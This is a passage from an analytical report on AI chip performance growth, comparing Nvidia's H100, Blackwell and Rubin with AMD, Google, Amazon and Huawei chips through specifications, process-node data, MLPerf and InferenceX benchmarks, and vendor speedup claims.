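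Nvidia can therefore gain again by enlarging the block, as it has done repeatedly. Patel and colleagues believed that the units had grown from 32×32 in the H100 to 64×64 in Blackwell and could reach 128×128 in Rubin. Google already uses 256×256 units. Each enlargement helps less than the last, because once arithmetic uses most of the energy, there is little overhead left to cut. Larger units are also harder to program and to keep full, and a defect in one can disable more of the chip. Nvidia builds spare circuits into its dies and switches off faulty ones, so the H100's die has 18,432 ordinary FP32 cores but no H100 on sale uses more than 16,896. This kind of repair would work less well with a few very large matrix units.

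In Rubin, NVIDIA doubled the work each Tensor Core does per cycle by enlarging the block it multiplies, only along the dimension the two matrices share. A multiplication that needed four passes on Blackwell now needs two. The doubling seems to apply only to the narrow formats. Compared with the faster rack version of Blackwell, Rubin's peak rose 3.5× in FP8 but 1.6× in FP16, a roughly twofold difference.

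Sparsity has a harder limit. When two of every four numbers are zero, the chip stores only the other two and a short code for their positions. It uses the code to pick out the matching inputs and does half the multiplications. Another doubling would require three zeros in every four, and a model loses information with each number its developers force to zero.

Nvidia has instead begun to apply the two-in-four pattern to other numbers. The A100 generation exploited zeros among a model's weights, the fixed numbers learned in training. Rubin can also exploit sparsity in numbers computed while the model is running, such as a language model's scores for how much each earlier word matters to the next one. The chip compresses these scores into the pattern, so the softmax step and the multiplication that follows have fewer numbers to process. This brings sparsity to more of the job, but it can still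 save at most half the work of any one multiplication.

### From the H100 to Rubin

The specifications show how these sources combined in the last two steps. Speeds are dense FP16 peaks in TFLOP/s.

| | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing class | 5 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
| Narrowest floating-point format | FP8 | FP4 | FP4 |
| Compute dies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Transistors | 80 billion | 208 billion | 336 billion |
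| FP16 speed | 990 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| FP16 speed per die | 990 | 1,125 | 2,000 |
| FP16 speed per billion transistors | 12.4 | 10.8 | 11.9 |

Between the H100 and the B200, FP16 speed rose 2.3× per package but only 1.14× per die. Both chips are made on the same class of process node. Without a new one, Nvidia got most of the gain by putting two dies in one package. Rubin has the same number of compute dies as the B200, but each die is 1.8 times as fast.

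The bottom row looks worse for Nvidia, because FP16 speed per transistor has not improved since 2022. The whole fourfold rise in FP16 speed from the H100 to Rubin came from having 4.2 times as many transistors. With the rack version of Blackwell, at 2,500 TFLOP/s, the row is even flatter, at 12.4, 12.0 and 11.9. The A100 delivered less than 6 TFLOP/s per billion transistors, and the H100 roughly doubled that in one generation.

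Nvidia has put its effort into narrower formats. A second calculation measures the resulting gain by comparing each chip's peak speed in its narrowest format, as Huang's law does, but without sparsity. The H100 has no FP4 circuits, so it processes 4-bit numbers at its FP8 speed.

| Source | H100 to B200 | B200 to Rubin | H100 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute dies | 2× | 1× | 2× |
| More transistors per die | 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.1× |
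| More FP8 speed per transistor | 0.9× | 2.4× | 2.1× |
| From FP8 to FP4 | 2× | 1× | 2× |
| Total | 4.5× | 3.9× | 17.7× |

Over the two steps together, each of the four sources contributed about one doubling, but the steps were very different. The B200 got almost all of its gain from a second die and a narrower format, and delivered slightly less FP8 speed per transistor than the H100. Rubin gained nothing from either of those, but improved almost as much through more transistors and a better design for 8-bit arithmetic. That makes Rubin much better evidence for premise 3 than the B200.

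How much of the gain is credited to "format" and how much to "design" depends partly on which format the comparison starts from. If it starts from FP16 speed per transistor, design contributed nothing over the two steps and narrower formats contributed 4.4×. Both descriptions are accurate, because Nvidia raised 8-bit speed per transistor by giving more of the chip to narrow formats and less to others, such as 8-bit whole numbers, whose circuits it has largely removed. A chip maker can repeat this only while it still has circuits for other formats to cut.

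The 1.6× gain in "transistors per die" may reflect some extra silicon as well as smaller transistors. NVIDIA's count of 336 billion for Rubin covers the full chip, and Patel and colleagues expected the package to include two smaller input and output tiles besides the compute dies, freeing perhaps 20–30% of each compute die for arithmetic. The count omits the memory stacked beside the dies, which has another 2.5 trillion transistors according to the hardware site Wccftech.

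### What manufacturing still adds

TSMC publishes the expected benefits of each process node. It quotes speed and power as alternatives, so a designer can have the full speed gain at the same power or the full power saving at the same speed, but not both. "Logic" means the circuits that calculate, as opposed to memory and the analog circuits that handle signals. N3E is the main 3 nm process, N2 is the first 2 nm process, and A14 is N2's successor, due in 2028.

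| Step | Speed | or power | Logic density | Whole-chip density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 to N3E | +18–20% | −30–34% | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| N3E to N2 | +10–15% | −25–30% | up to 1.2× | 1.15× |
| N2 to A14 | up to +15% | up to −30% | over 1.2× | – |

The figures come from TSMC, except for most of the whole-chip densities, which Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Reveals 2nm Node* and the site's later reports collected from company briefings. SemiWiki, a site for chip engineers, noted that TSMC's conference paper on N2 left out technical details that such papers normally include. TSMC has little reason to understate the progress of its own products, so the table is more likely to overstate the gains than to understate them.

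A designer who moved an existing chip to a new node and filled the same area with more transistors could raise performance by the density gain times the speed gain. That is 1.3 × 1.18, or about 1.5×, from N5 to N3E, and 1.15 × 1.15, or about 1.3×, from N3E to N2. The chip would also use 30% and 15% more power, respectively, because each of the additional transistors would draw as much as the existing ones. TSMC began mass production of N3E in mid-2023 and of N2 in late 2025. At that pace, a gain of 1.3× per node doubles performance about every six years.

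3DTested's *TSMC claims 4.2X efficiency gain over a decade from N7 to A14* describes a TSMC slide comparing its nodes from 2018 to 2028. TSMC expects speed at equal power to rise 1.83× over that decade and energy efficiency to rise 4.2×. Speed would then double every 11 or 12 years and efficiency about every five. TSMC presented the slide as evidence that Moore's law is alive. It's decent evidence that progress continues, but progress was faster under Dennard scaling, when a single step of κ = 1.4 took two or three years and made transistors 1.4 times as fast and about 2.7 times as energy-efficient.

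Memory cells limit density gains. Processors keep the data they are working on in SRAM, a fast type of memory on the same die, and Patel and colleagues wrote that SRAM hardly shrinks in the move to 3 nm. The gap between the two density columns shows the effect. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC's whole-chip figure assumes a chip that is 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog. When logic density rises 1.6×, the logic shrinks from 50% to 31% of the original chip's area. The whole chip shrinks to 77% of that area, so memory and analog together still take up 46%, only about 9% less than before.

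The same calculation for N2 gives about another 9%. So the shrinking hasn't stopped completely, and TSMC describes N2's SRAM, at about 38 million bits per square millimetre, as its densest. But if only the logic shrank, this chip could never get smaller than half its present size. Makers can save money by moving memory or input and output circuits onto separate dies built with an older process, but this adds packaging.

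Manufacturing gains can therefore continue, at least for a few more years. TSMC says that A14 is on schedule and that its yield, the share of chips that work, is ahead of plan. Before A14, TSMC will offer A16, a 2 nm-class process that delivers power through the back of the wafer. Tom's Hardware lists A16 as 8–10% faster and 7–10% denser than N2P, the improved 2 nm process. But a chip maker that wants to double performance every two years must find most of the gain elsewhere.

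### Cost per transistor

Moore's original argument was about the cost of each component, which density alone doesn't determine. A denser process makes transistors cheaper only if the price of a wafer, the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts the dies, rises by a smaller percentage than the density. For the whole-chip mix in TSMC's figures, the cost per transistor would stay the same if the wafer price rose 30% from N5 to N3E and 15% from N3E to N2.

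TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, but trade-press reports in 2024 and 2025 commonly put a 3 nm wafer at around $20,000 and a 2 nm wafer at around $30,000. If those figures are right, the price rose by half while density rose by 15%, so each transistor costs about 30% more on the newer process. This estimate could be well off, because large customers negotiate their own prices and a new process normally becomes cheaper as yields improve. But with a 2 nm wafer at $30,000, a 3 nm wafer would have to cost more than $26,000, rather than $20,000, for the cost per transistor to have fallen.

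This matters for Nvidia because all of its recent FP16 growth comes from adding transistors. For decades, each new node made transistors much cheaper, so chip makers could add more without raising the price of a chip. If the cost per transistor is flat or rising, a chip with 1.6 times as many transistors costs at least 1.6 times as much to make, and the customer pays for that in some form.

### More dies, and Rubin Ultra

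The machines that print circuits onto a wafer can expose only about 850 square millimetres at a time, an area called the reticle limit. Nvidia's largest dies have been close to this limit for years, and Nvidia says both of Rubin's compute dies are at it. To use more silicon in one chip, the company has to join dies together. The K80 of 2014 had two dies, but the link between them was slow and software had to treat them as separate GPUs. Blackwell also has two dies, and its link is fast enough for them to work as one GPU.

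Joining dies saves the customer space and communication time, but it doesn't make the silicon cheaper or more capable. Doubling the number of dies doubles the wafer area needed, which is scarce. The Taiwanese outlet Next Apple, citing the research firm TrendForce, reported that AI chips would take 36% of the world's 3 nm capacity in 2026, up from 5% in 2025.

Chip makers answer that this kind of list always makes progress look exhausted, because it covers only ideas that engineers have already used. In *Wide Horizons*, another post on Nvidia's blog, Merritt reported that Dally sees "a rich pipeline of ideas for future speedups", including still simpler number formats, more sparsity, and better circuits for memory and communication. Nvidia also argues that the single chip is becoming the wrong thing to measure. It now designs processors, networking, cooling and software together, which it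 calls "extreme co-design", and treats the whole data centre as one computer.

Rubin lends this reply some support. It more than doubled 8-bit speed per transistor without a new number format or an extra die. In 2023, few outsiders would have predicted such a gain from Dally's four factors.

Rubin Ultra is a tougher test because Nvidia announced in advance which source of gain it would use. Under the March 2025 plan, the chip would double Rubin's speed by using four dies instead of two, and its package would hold a terabyte of memory, more than three times Rubin's. That plan now appears to have failed. In April 2026, TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) cited a report in the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times that factories were preparing for a two-die chip. A four-die package would have been 7.5 to 8 times the reticle limit,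 which would have sharply reduced yield and raised costs.

At the end of June, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) described a report that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die version over manufacturing concerns. The Decoder, a technology news site, also reported the cancellation, citing SemiAnalysis, and wrote that only the two-die version remained.

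Nvidia has also delayed or scaled back other parts of the design. A week later, James (2026) wrote in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* that faults in a large circuit board had held up the new rack, and that customers had rejected a stopgap. In September, Wang (2026) reported in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* that Nvidia would stack memory eight layers high instead of twelve.

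These reports rest on analysts and unnamed suppliers, and Nvidia has not accepted them. In July the company responded that "our roadmap is intact", but Huang did not address the rumoured delay to the rack (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). Still, the reports come from several sources and agree on the number of dies.

If they are correct, Rubin Ultra will have the same number of compute dies as Rubin, made on the same 3 nm class of process and probably using the same formats. Its peak speed per package would then be close to Rubin's, unless Nvidia raises the clock or changes the dies themselves. Nvidia could still produce a new design with Feynman in 2028, so one cancelled product doesn't refute the claim that new ideas replace old ones, but it does show that the replacement can arrive late. Nvidia had planned to double performance in 2027 by adding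 silicon, the most straightforward source on the list, and had no other gain of similar size ready when that proved too difficult.

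## Measured speed on real AI work

The gains described so far are all in peak speed. On real tasks, Rubin's lead over Blackwell Ultra, the refreshed version of the previous design, ranges from 1.4× to 30×. The smaller gains come from training AI models, and the larger ones from running finished models for users who want fast replies. Peak arithmetic speed rose by 1.6× to 3.5× between the two chips, depending on the number format, so some tasks gain less than the increase in peak speed and others seem to gain far more.

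### The roofline model

A chip can fetch data from memory and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace. Computer scientists at Berkeley turned this into a simple formula in 2009:

speed = min(peak arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth × intensity)

Intensity is the number of operations a task performs for each byte it fetches. The roofline model gets its name from the graph of speed against intensity, where the line slopes upwards and then goes flat at the peak rate, like a roof.

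A language model with 100 billion weights in FP8, which uses one byte per weight, takes up 100 GB. To write one token (a word or part of a word), a B200 chip reads all 100 GB and does one multiply-and-add, or two operations, with each weight. The chip can read 8 TB/s, so the reading takes 12.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.04 milliseconds. It can therefore write at most 80 tokens a second for a single user, and its arithmetic circuits run at 0.4% of their peak.

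Serving many users at once makes much better use of the chip, which can then read each weight once and apply it to every user's next token. According to Tom's Hardware, this is why throughput per GPU is highest with many simultaneous requests. The figures below are the maximum the formula allows for this model, in tokens per second across all users.

| Users served together | B200 | Rubin | Gain |
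|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 220 | 2.75× |
| 100 | 8,000 | 22,000 | 2.75× |
| 1,000 | 22,500 | 87,500 | 3.9× |

Memory bandwidth limits speed up to about 280 users on the B200 and 400 on Rubin, so Rubin's advantage there is 2.75×, the ratio of the two chips' bandwidths. With 1,000 users, arithmetic speed limits both chips, and Rubin's advantage rises to 3.9×, the ratio of their FP8 specifications.

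Real models are harder to serve than this because the chip also keeps a cache of intermediate results for each conversation, known as the KV cache. It has to read each user's cache separately, so adding users doesn't reduce the amount of data it reads for each one. In long conversations, memory speed can therefore limit the chip however many people it serves. Training processes thousands of tokens together, so arithmetic speed is more often the limit there.

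### Growth in memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth has improved much more slowly than arithmetic speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the size and bandwidth of the memory on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, or about 23% growth a year, while FP16 arithmetic speed grew 62% a year. At those rates, the number of operations a chip can do for each byte it fetches doubles every two and a half years, so programs have to do more operations per byte to use the chip's full arithmetic speed.

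Rubin is an exception because its memory bandwidth rose to 22 TB/s from Blackwell's 8 in 22 months, an increase that would have taken almost five years at the historical rate. Bandwidth had also jumped from 3.35 TB/s on the H100 to 8 on the B200, but the B200 has eight stacks of memory where the H100 has five. Rubin still has eight, so its whole gain comes from HBM4, a new type of memory that has twice as many data connections per stack and runs them faster. For premise 3, this is a better kind of progress than adding a die, and it most helps the kinds of work that peak figures describe least accurately.

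### Training

MLPerf is the industry's main set of speed tests for AI hardware. MLCommons, a consortium that includes the chip makers, runs it, and the makers and their customers submit the results. The training tests measure how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of accuracy (Koparkar, 2026, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*). This removes much of the difficulty of comparing systems that use different number formats. A company may use 4-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, but if the lower precision slows the model's learning, the extra time counts against it.

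Rubin first appeared in MLPerf Training v6.1, the November 2026 round. NVIDIA (2026) compared it with the GB300 NVL72, the rack version of Blackwell Ultra, matching the number of GPUs within each pair of results.

| Test | Kind of model | GPUs | Rubin's gain per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | Large language model | 1,024 | 2× |
| gpt-oss 20B | Language model | 64 | 1.6× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Small language model | 72 | 1.6× |
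| Llama 2 70B LoRA | Language model, fine-tuning | 72 | 1.5× |
| FLUX.1 | Image generator | 72 | 1.5× |
| Qwen3.5 397B GRPO | Large language model, reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4× |
| DLRMv4 | Recommendation system | 128 | 1.4× |

The geometric mean speedup is about 1.56×. Only DeepSeek-V3 came close to doubling, taking 4.14 minutes instead of 8.03, a speedup of 1.94×. It was also by far the largest run, so Rubin's faster links between GPUs may have helped it more than the smaller runs.

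The mean is well below the 3.5× rise in peak FP8 speed. One likely reason is that a training run includes a lot besides matrix multiplication, which limits how much faster multiplication can shorten the whole run. Suppose FP8 multiplication took half the time on the older system and became 3.5 times as fast, while nothing else improved. The new run would take 0.5 + 0.5/3.5 = 0.64 of the old time, a gain of 1.56×. This is only an illustration, since the real split must vary between tests and other parts of Rubin did improve.

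Blackwell Ultra is a high baseline because it reached the market only about a year before Rubin. At 1.56× a year, performance doubles every 19 months. The gain over the original Blackwell would be larger, but this round doesn't include that comparison.

For the previous generation, the best comparison is with Nvidia's own earlier submissions. In November 2024, Nvidia reported that its first Blackwell entries trained two language models 2 and 2.2 times as fast per GPU as Hopper, the design behind the H100. A year later, it reported that Blackwell Ultra was nearly five times as fast as Hopper on one of the two, the Llama 2 test. By then Nvidia had improved its software and begun to train in FP4, so much of the increase from 2.2× to 5× did not come from the refreshed chip. Rubin's 1.5× speedup on the same test brings the total since Hopper to roughly sevenfold in four years, or a doubling about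 every 17 months. This supports premise 1 reasonably well if gains from better software and narrower number formats count.

Training time also depends on the number of GPUs, however. Rubin had the fastest time on six of the seven tests, but Nvidia set the DeepSeek-V3 record with 10,240 of the older GB300 GPUs. The training job spreads well over many chips. When Nvidia went from 256 Rubin GPUs to 1,024, the time fell from 16 minutes to about four. A laboratory can therefore double its training speed by buying twice as many chips, so reports of shorter training times are weak evidence that the chips themselves are faster.

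### Serving many users quickly

Nvidia reports much larger gains for inference. Rubin first appeared in MLPerf's regular inference tests in September 2026 (Schilling, 2026, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*). That round also added tests with AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and call other programs (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Benchmarks That Beat Peak FLOPS*). In November, MLCommons introduced a new benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints v1.0, which sends agents' requests to a system through the same kind of interface that customers use.

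Agents put a heavy load on memory. In the Endpoints benchmark's coding and office tasks, the median amount of text the model must consider grows from about 30,000 tokens at its first response to about 200,000 by its 300th. The benchmark compares the model's calls to other programs with reference answers. A separate set of programming problems tests whether the model can still finish whole tasks, so a company can't gain speed by quietly making the model worse.

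NVIDIA (2026) used this benchmark to calculate that Rubin delivers more than 10× the throughput per kilowatt of the GB300. The comparison uses Kimi K3, a large open model, and requires an average speed of at least 50 tokens a second for each user. The GB300 result is final, but Rubin's is provisional. Nvidia lists the raw numbers in a footnote, and the ratios can be calculated from them.

| | GB300 | Rubin | Ratio |
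|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 48 | 32 | 0.67× |
| Simultaneous requests | 48 | 1,024 | 21× |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 2,210 | 41,414 | 19× |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 46 | 1,294 | 28× |
| Power | 60 kW | 101 kW | 1.7× |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 37 | 410 | 11× |
| Tokens per second per user | 56.2 | 50.4 | 0.9× |

The gain per GPU is 28×, even larger than the advertised one, though none of Rubin's specifications rose by nearly that much. The difference arises because each GB300 GPU was handling one request and each Rubin GPU 32, as the second row shows. The GB300 system could only just reach the required speed, so it had to serve just a few users each time it read the model's weights.

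A simple model gives the same kind of result. Suppose an older system generates one token for every user in each step, and a step takes 18 milliseconds to read the weights plus 0.1 milliseconds per user. A new system does everything twice as fast.

| Speed promised to each user | Users, older system | Users, newer system | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens/s | 820 | 1,820 | 2.2× |
| 50 tokens/s | 20 | 220 | 11× |
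| 60 tokens/s | 0 | 153 | infinite |

At 50 tokens a second, each step can take at most 20 milliseconds, and the older system uses 18 of them on fixed overhead. Halving that overhead leaves 11 milliseconds for serving users instead of 2. At 60 tokens a second, each step must finish in under 17 milliseconds, so the older system can't reach that speed. Someone who chooses the response speed after seeing both systems' curves can therefore make the gain almost as large as they like.

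The 11× figure applies to a company that has promised its customers at least 50 tokens a second, but it doesn't mean that Rubin is eleven times as fast. Nvidia's comparison using the same number of simultaneous requests is a better measure of the hardware. In that test, Rubin answered three to five times as fast across three models. That is still a large gain, and somewhat more than the increase in bandwidth alone would give.

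At the two points in the table, Rubin's users also got their tokens about 10% more slowly than the GB300's. The slowest tenth of requests took at least 4.7 seconds to return a first token on Rubin, compared with 2.3 on the GB300. The GB300 could probably have served some more users before its speed per user fell to Rubin's 50.4 tokens a second, which would have reduced Rubin's gain.

The choice of load matters just as much within one product. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two Endpoints results for Rubin systems of the same class. With five simultaneous requests, total output was 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, total output was 61 times as high, at 48,929 tokens a second, but each user got only 32.

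### Claims of 30× and more

In August 2026, Nvidia had announced a still larger gain, of up to 30× per megawatt over the GB300. Nvidia measured this itself on recorded coding sessions from AgentX, a benchmark by SemiAnalysis, which had not yet reviewed the result (Koparkar 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*). The figure is for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, at 160 tokens per second for each user. This speed is about three times that in the Endpoints comparison, so the older system was probably even closer to the point where it can serve hardly any users.

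Reported gains for the previous generational step are similar. On the same workload and model, Nvidia puts the GB300 at up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. For Kimi K3, it gives up to 80×. IT-Online reported a gain of up to 50× over Hopper, based on other SemiAnalysis tests. On AgentPerf, a benchmark by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, Nvidia claims up to 20×. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* lists detailed AgentPerf figures of 61,400 agents per megawatt against 2,600 (24×) and 57.5 agents per GPU against 1.4 (41×).

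All these numbers are for nearly the same pair of chips, but they range from 15× to 80× because the models, response speeds and units differ. Multiplying them together is also misleading. Multiplying 15× by 30×, for example, would make Rubin 450 times as good as the H200, when its peak FP8 speed is about nine times as high.

Rack design probably explains much of the gap between the 15× and the 80×. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take 1.4 TB even at 4 bits each. Nvidia's comparison uses H200 servers with eight GPUs, whose combined memory is about 1.1 TB. Kimi K3 doesn't fit in one server, so at least two have to share it over a much slower network. DeepSeek V4 Pro takes 0.8 TB, so it fits in one. A GB300 rack joins 72 GPUs with fast links and has about 20 TB, enough for either model and many conversations. The improvement is real for a buyer of the rack, but it comes mainly from connecting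 more chips, not from each chip calculating faster. Rubin's racks also have 72 GPUs, so they don't get this gain over the GB300.

### What InferenceX shows

Readers can use SemiAnalysis's own data to check how much these ratios depend on response speed. Its benchmark, InferenceX, runs popular models on chips from several makers and repeats a test when the software or another part of the set-up changes. SemiAnalysis's *About InferenceX* says that the test scripts and logs are public, so that anyone with the same hardware can repeat a result.

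AgentX, the part of InferenceX that imitates coding agents, replays the lengths, pauses and branching of recorded sessions with substitute text. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), the firm's paper on the test, puts the cost of the dataset at more than $3 million and argues that older tests, which use one fixed-length prompt and one reply, misrepresent current use. More than 95% of AgentX's input is text that the system has already processed. A system that can keep the results in its cache avoids most of the arithmetic, so memory and the routing of requests matter more than in the older tests.

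InferenceX's figures for the original B200 and the refreshed B300 are a useful example because the refresh left bandwidth unchanged. The table compares the two chips at two response speeds, using DeepSeek V4 Pro and one of the older tests. The data comes from SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* and runs up to 22 July 2026.

| Speed for each user | B200, tokens/s per GPU | B300, tokens/s per GPU | B300 compared with B200 |
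|---|---|---|---|
| 75 tokens/s | 255 | 247 | 3% lower |
| 100 tokens/s | 117 | 193 | 64% higher |

The refresh would seem worthless to a buyer who needs 75 tokens a second, but a big success to one who needs 100. Raising the required speed by a third cut the B200's output by more than half, the same steep drop as in the simple model above. The chips also ran different software, because SemiAnalysis uses the best working combination for each, and this may explain part of the reversal. In the agent test at 50 tokens a second, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* lists the B300 as 10% more expensive to run than the B200.

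These data predate Rubin's addition to InferenceX, so they can't confirm the 30× figure. They make 30× believable as the largest gap between two curves, but not as a typical one.

### Software gains on the same chip

Better software can speed up an installed chip, sometimes by more than a new generation does. In MLPerf Inference v6.0, earlier in 2026, Nvidia's GB300 systems processed 2.77 times as much per GPU on a reasoning test as they had in their debut six months before. Nutanix reported that Steve McDowell, an analyst at NAND Research, attributed almost all of the gain to software. For comparison, Rubin's average gain over the GB300 in training was 1.56×.

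Better software also speeds up older chips. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes how the company's code-optimising system, Maxwell, rewrote the software that serves DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on B200s. Peak throughput was three times that of vLLM, a widely used open-source program, and higher than every comparable published result for the GB300. doubleAI sells this kind of optimisation and chose the model, so other workloads may gain less. Still, if a B200 with good software can beat a GB300 with ordinary software, comparing generations tells us little about the hardware unless the software on both chips is equally well tuned.

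Most of these methods reduce waiting. Reading a user's prompt is mainly arithmetic, while writing the reply is mainly memory traffic, so operators can give the two stages to separate groups of GPUs and tune each group for its stage. They can send a returning user to the GPU that still holds the earlier conversation. They can also have the model guess several tokens ahead and check the guesses in one pass, so reading the weights once may produce more than one token. By AgentX's launch, programmers had tested over 70 changes to public serving software against it, according to Quilici and colleagues.

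If software only removes waiting, a chip that starts at a fifth of its roofline can gain at most fivefold without better hardware. Guessing ahead and reusing old results can go further because they change how much work there is to do, but they also work on older chips. Little of this progress is therefore specific to any one generation of chips. An exception is software that relies on a new circuit, such as training in FP4, which Hopper can't do.

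Testing both chips in the same round, as in the training results above, is the fairest way to isolate the effect of the hardware. Even then, the newer chip is at a disadvantage because programmers have had less time to work with it. Nvidia has already rerun three of the training tests on Rubin with newer software and got shorter times. If Rubin improves as the GB300 did, its lead will grow beyond 1.56×.

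### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

On 9 November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that gives each chip a single score for inference performance. The index, introduced in *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026), accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s, and expresses each score as a multiple of the GB300's. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the reason for the index is that inference can improve much more than raw computing speed suggests.

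Recent growth looks faster when measured with the index. Li (2026), in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, combined the index with chip sales data and found that total capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×. At those rates, agent capacity doubles about every five and a half months and 8-bit capacity in just under nine. Both rates include growth in the number of chips, so neither is a gain per generation. Dividing one by the other removes most of that effect and shows that capacity to run agents rose about 1.8-fold in a year for each unit of 8-bit computing capacity.

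This is surprising, since the index includes memory, and memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic for most of Nvidia's history. The likely reason is that racks of 72 GPUs replaced eight-GPU servers. The B200 improved on the H100 by similar factors in FP8 speed and bandwidth, but the racks gave each model far more memory and much faster links between chips. If so, part of the extra growth came from another one-time change, like the introduction of matrix units, and the 1.8-fold rise is a poor forecast for later years.

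For premise 1, the index still corrects the error of judging the latest chips by FLOP/s alone, which understates how much more inference they can do. The 30× figure overstates it. The index does not apply to training, where the gain from Blackwell Ultra to Rubin has so far been smaller than the rise in peak FP8 speed.

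## AI chips from AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei

Some other makers' AI chips, like Nvidia's, still roughly double in peak speed each generation. AMD's newest chip is twice as fast at 16 bits as the one before it, and Google's Ironwood was two and a half times as fast as its predecessor. Amazon's latest chip is barely faster than its predecessor at 16 bits but nearly twice as fast at 8 bits. Huawei, which US export rules have cut off from the most advanced factories, has increased performance mainly by joining more silicon together.

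The table gives each package's peak dense 16-bit performance, in either FP16 or BF16. BF16 has fewer digits and a wider range than FP16 but runs at the same speed. Each gain is relative to the row above, with the doubling time in months in brackets.

| Chip | Launch | Status | 16-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Compute dies | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250X | November 2021 | Shipping | 383 | 3.2 | 2 | – |
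| AMD MI300X | December 2023 | Shipping | 1,307 | 5.3 | 8 | 3.4× (14) |
| AMD MI355X | June 2025 | Shipping | 2,517 | 8.0 | 8 | 1.9× (19) |
| AMD MI455X | July 2026 | Shipping since November | 5,033 | 23.3 | 8 | 2.0× (13) |
| Google TPU v5p | December 2023 | Shipping | 459 | 2.8 | 1 | – |
| Google TPU v6e | December 2024 | Shipping | 918 | 1.6 | 1 | 2.0× (12) |
| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | November 2025 | Shipping | 2,307 | 7.4 | 2 | 2.5× (8) |
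| Amazon Trainium1 | October 2022 | Shipping | 190 | 0.8 | 1 | – |
| Amazon Trainium2 | December 2024 | Shipping | 667 | 2.9 | 2 | 3.5× (14) |
| Amazon Trainium3 | December 2025 | Shipping | 671 | 4.9 | 2 | 1.0× |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 2023 | Shipping | 320–380 | 1.6 | 1 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | early 2025 | Shipping | 780 | 3.2 | 2 | 2.1–2.4× (about 20) |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | Shipping | about 500 | 1.6 | – | 0.6× |
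| Huawei Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | Announced | about 500 | 4.0 | – | – |

The figures in the table come from the makers, for example from AMD's specification pages, except the speeds of the 910B and 910C, which are outside estimates. Huawei gives speeds for the 950 series only in FP8 and FP4, so the table assumes that FP16 is half as fast as FP8, which is the usual ratio.

### AMD

AMD's latest doubling took 17 months instead of 13 if we count until customers got the chip. Peddie (2026), in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*, reports that the server maker Supermicro began shipping Helios, AMD's rack of 72 MI455X chips, in early November. AMD has also announced two related chips. The MI450X has the same arithmetic speed as the MI455X but less memory, and it has no availability date. The MI430X, for scientific computing, is due in 2027.

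A GPU's peak speed is the number of compute units, times the operations each unit does per clock cycle, times the clock speed. The FP16 calculations for AMD's four chips follow.

| Chip | Units | Operations per unit per cycle | Clock (GHz) | Peak (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI250X | 220 | 1,024 | 1.7 | 383 |
| MI300X | 304 | 2,048 | 2.1 | 1,307 |
| MI355X | 256 | 4,096 | 2.4 | 2,517 |
| MI455X | 256 | 8,192 | 2.4 | 5,033 |

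The work done per unit doubled three times, which accounts for 8× of the total 13× gain. The rest comes from a higher clock speed (1.4×) and more units (1.2×). The last doubling comes partly from a change in how units are counted, because each unit in the MI455X pairs two older compute units, according to xpu.pub (2026), a site on AI processors.

AMD's marketing, like Nvidia's, has compared chips using different number formats. In its data sheet for the MI300X, AMD advertised 13.7 times the AI performance of the MI250X by comparing sparse FP8 with dense FP16. With dense FP16 on both chips, the gain was 3.4×. FP8 doubled that, and sparsity doubled it again. In a more recent brochure, AMD claims that the MI455X has more than four times the 16-bit speed of the MI355X, but the company's own specifications show a factor of two.

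AMD's technical paper on the design confirms the fourfold gain at 8 and 4 bits and gives up to 2× for other formats. Rubin's gains over the B200, six months earlier, followed almost the same pattern. The two competing firms have therefore both chosen to favour narrow formats, presumably because they sell to the same customers.

ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* attributes much of the gain to a 72% increase in transistors, to 320 billion, and to TSMC's 2 nm process, which Nvidia doesn't yet use for its GPUs. The new process explains only part of the increase in transistors, since it fits only about 15% more of them onto a whole chip than 3 nm does. AMD also moved the dies underneath the compute dies from 6 nm to 3 nm, and it may have used more silicon. Power has also risen, from 1.4 kW for the MI355X to more than 2 kW for the MI455X, according to ServeTheHome.

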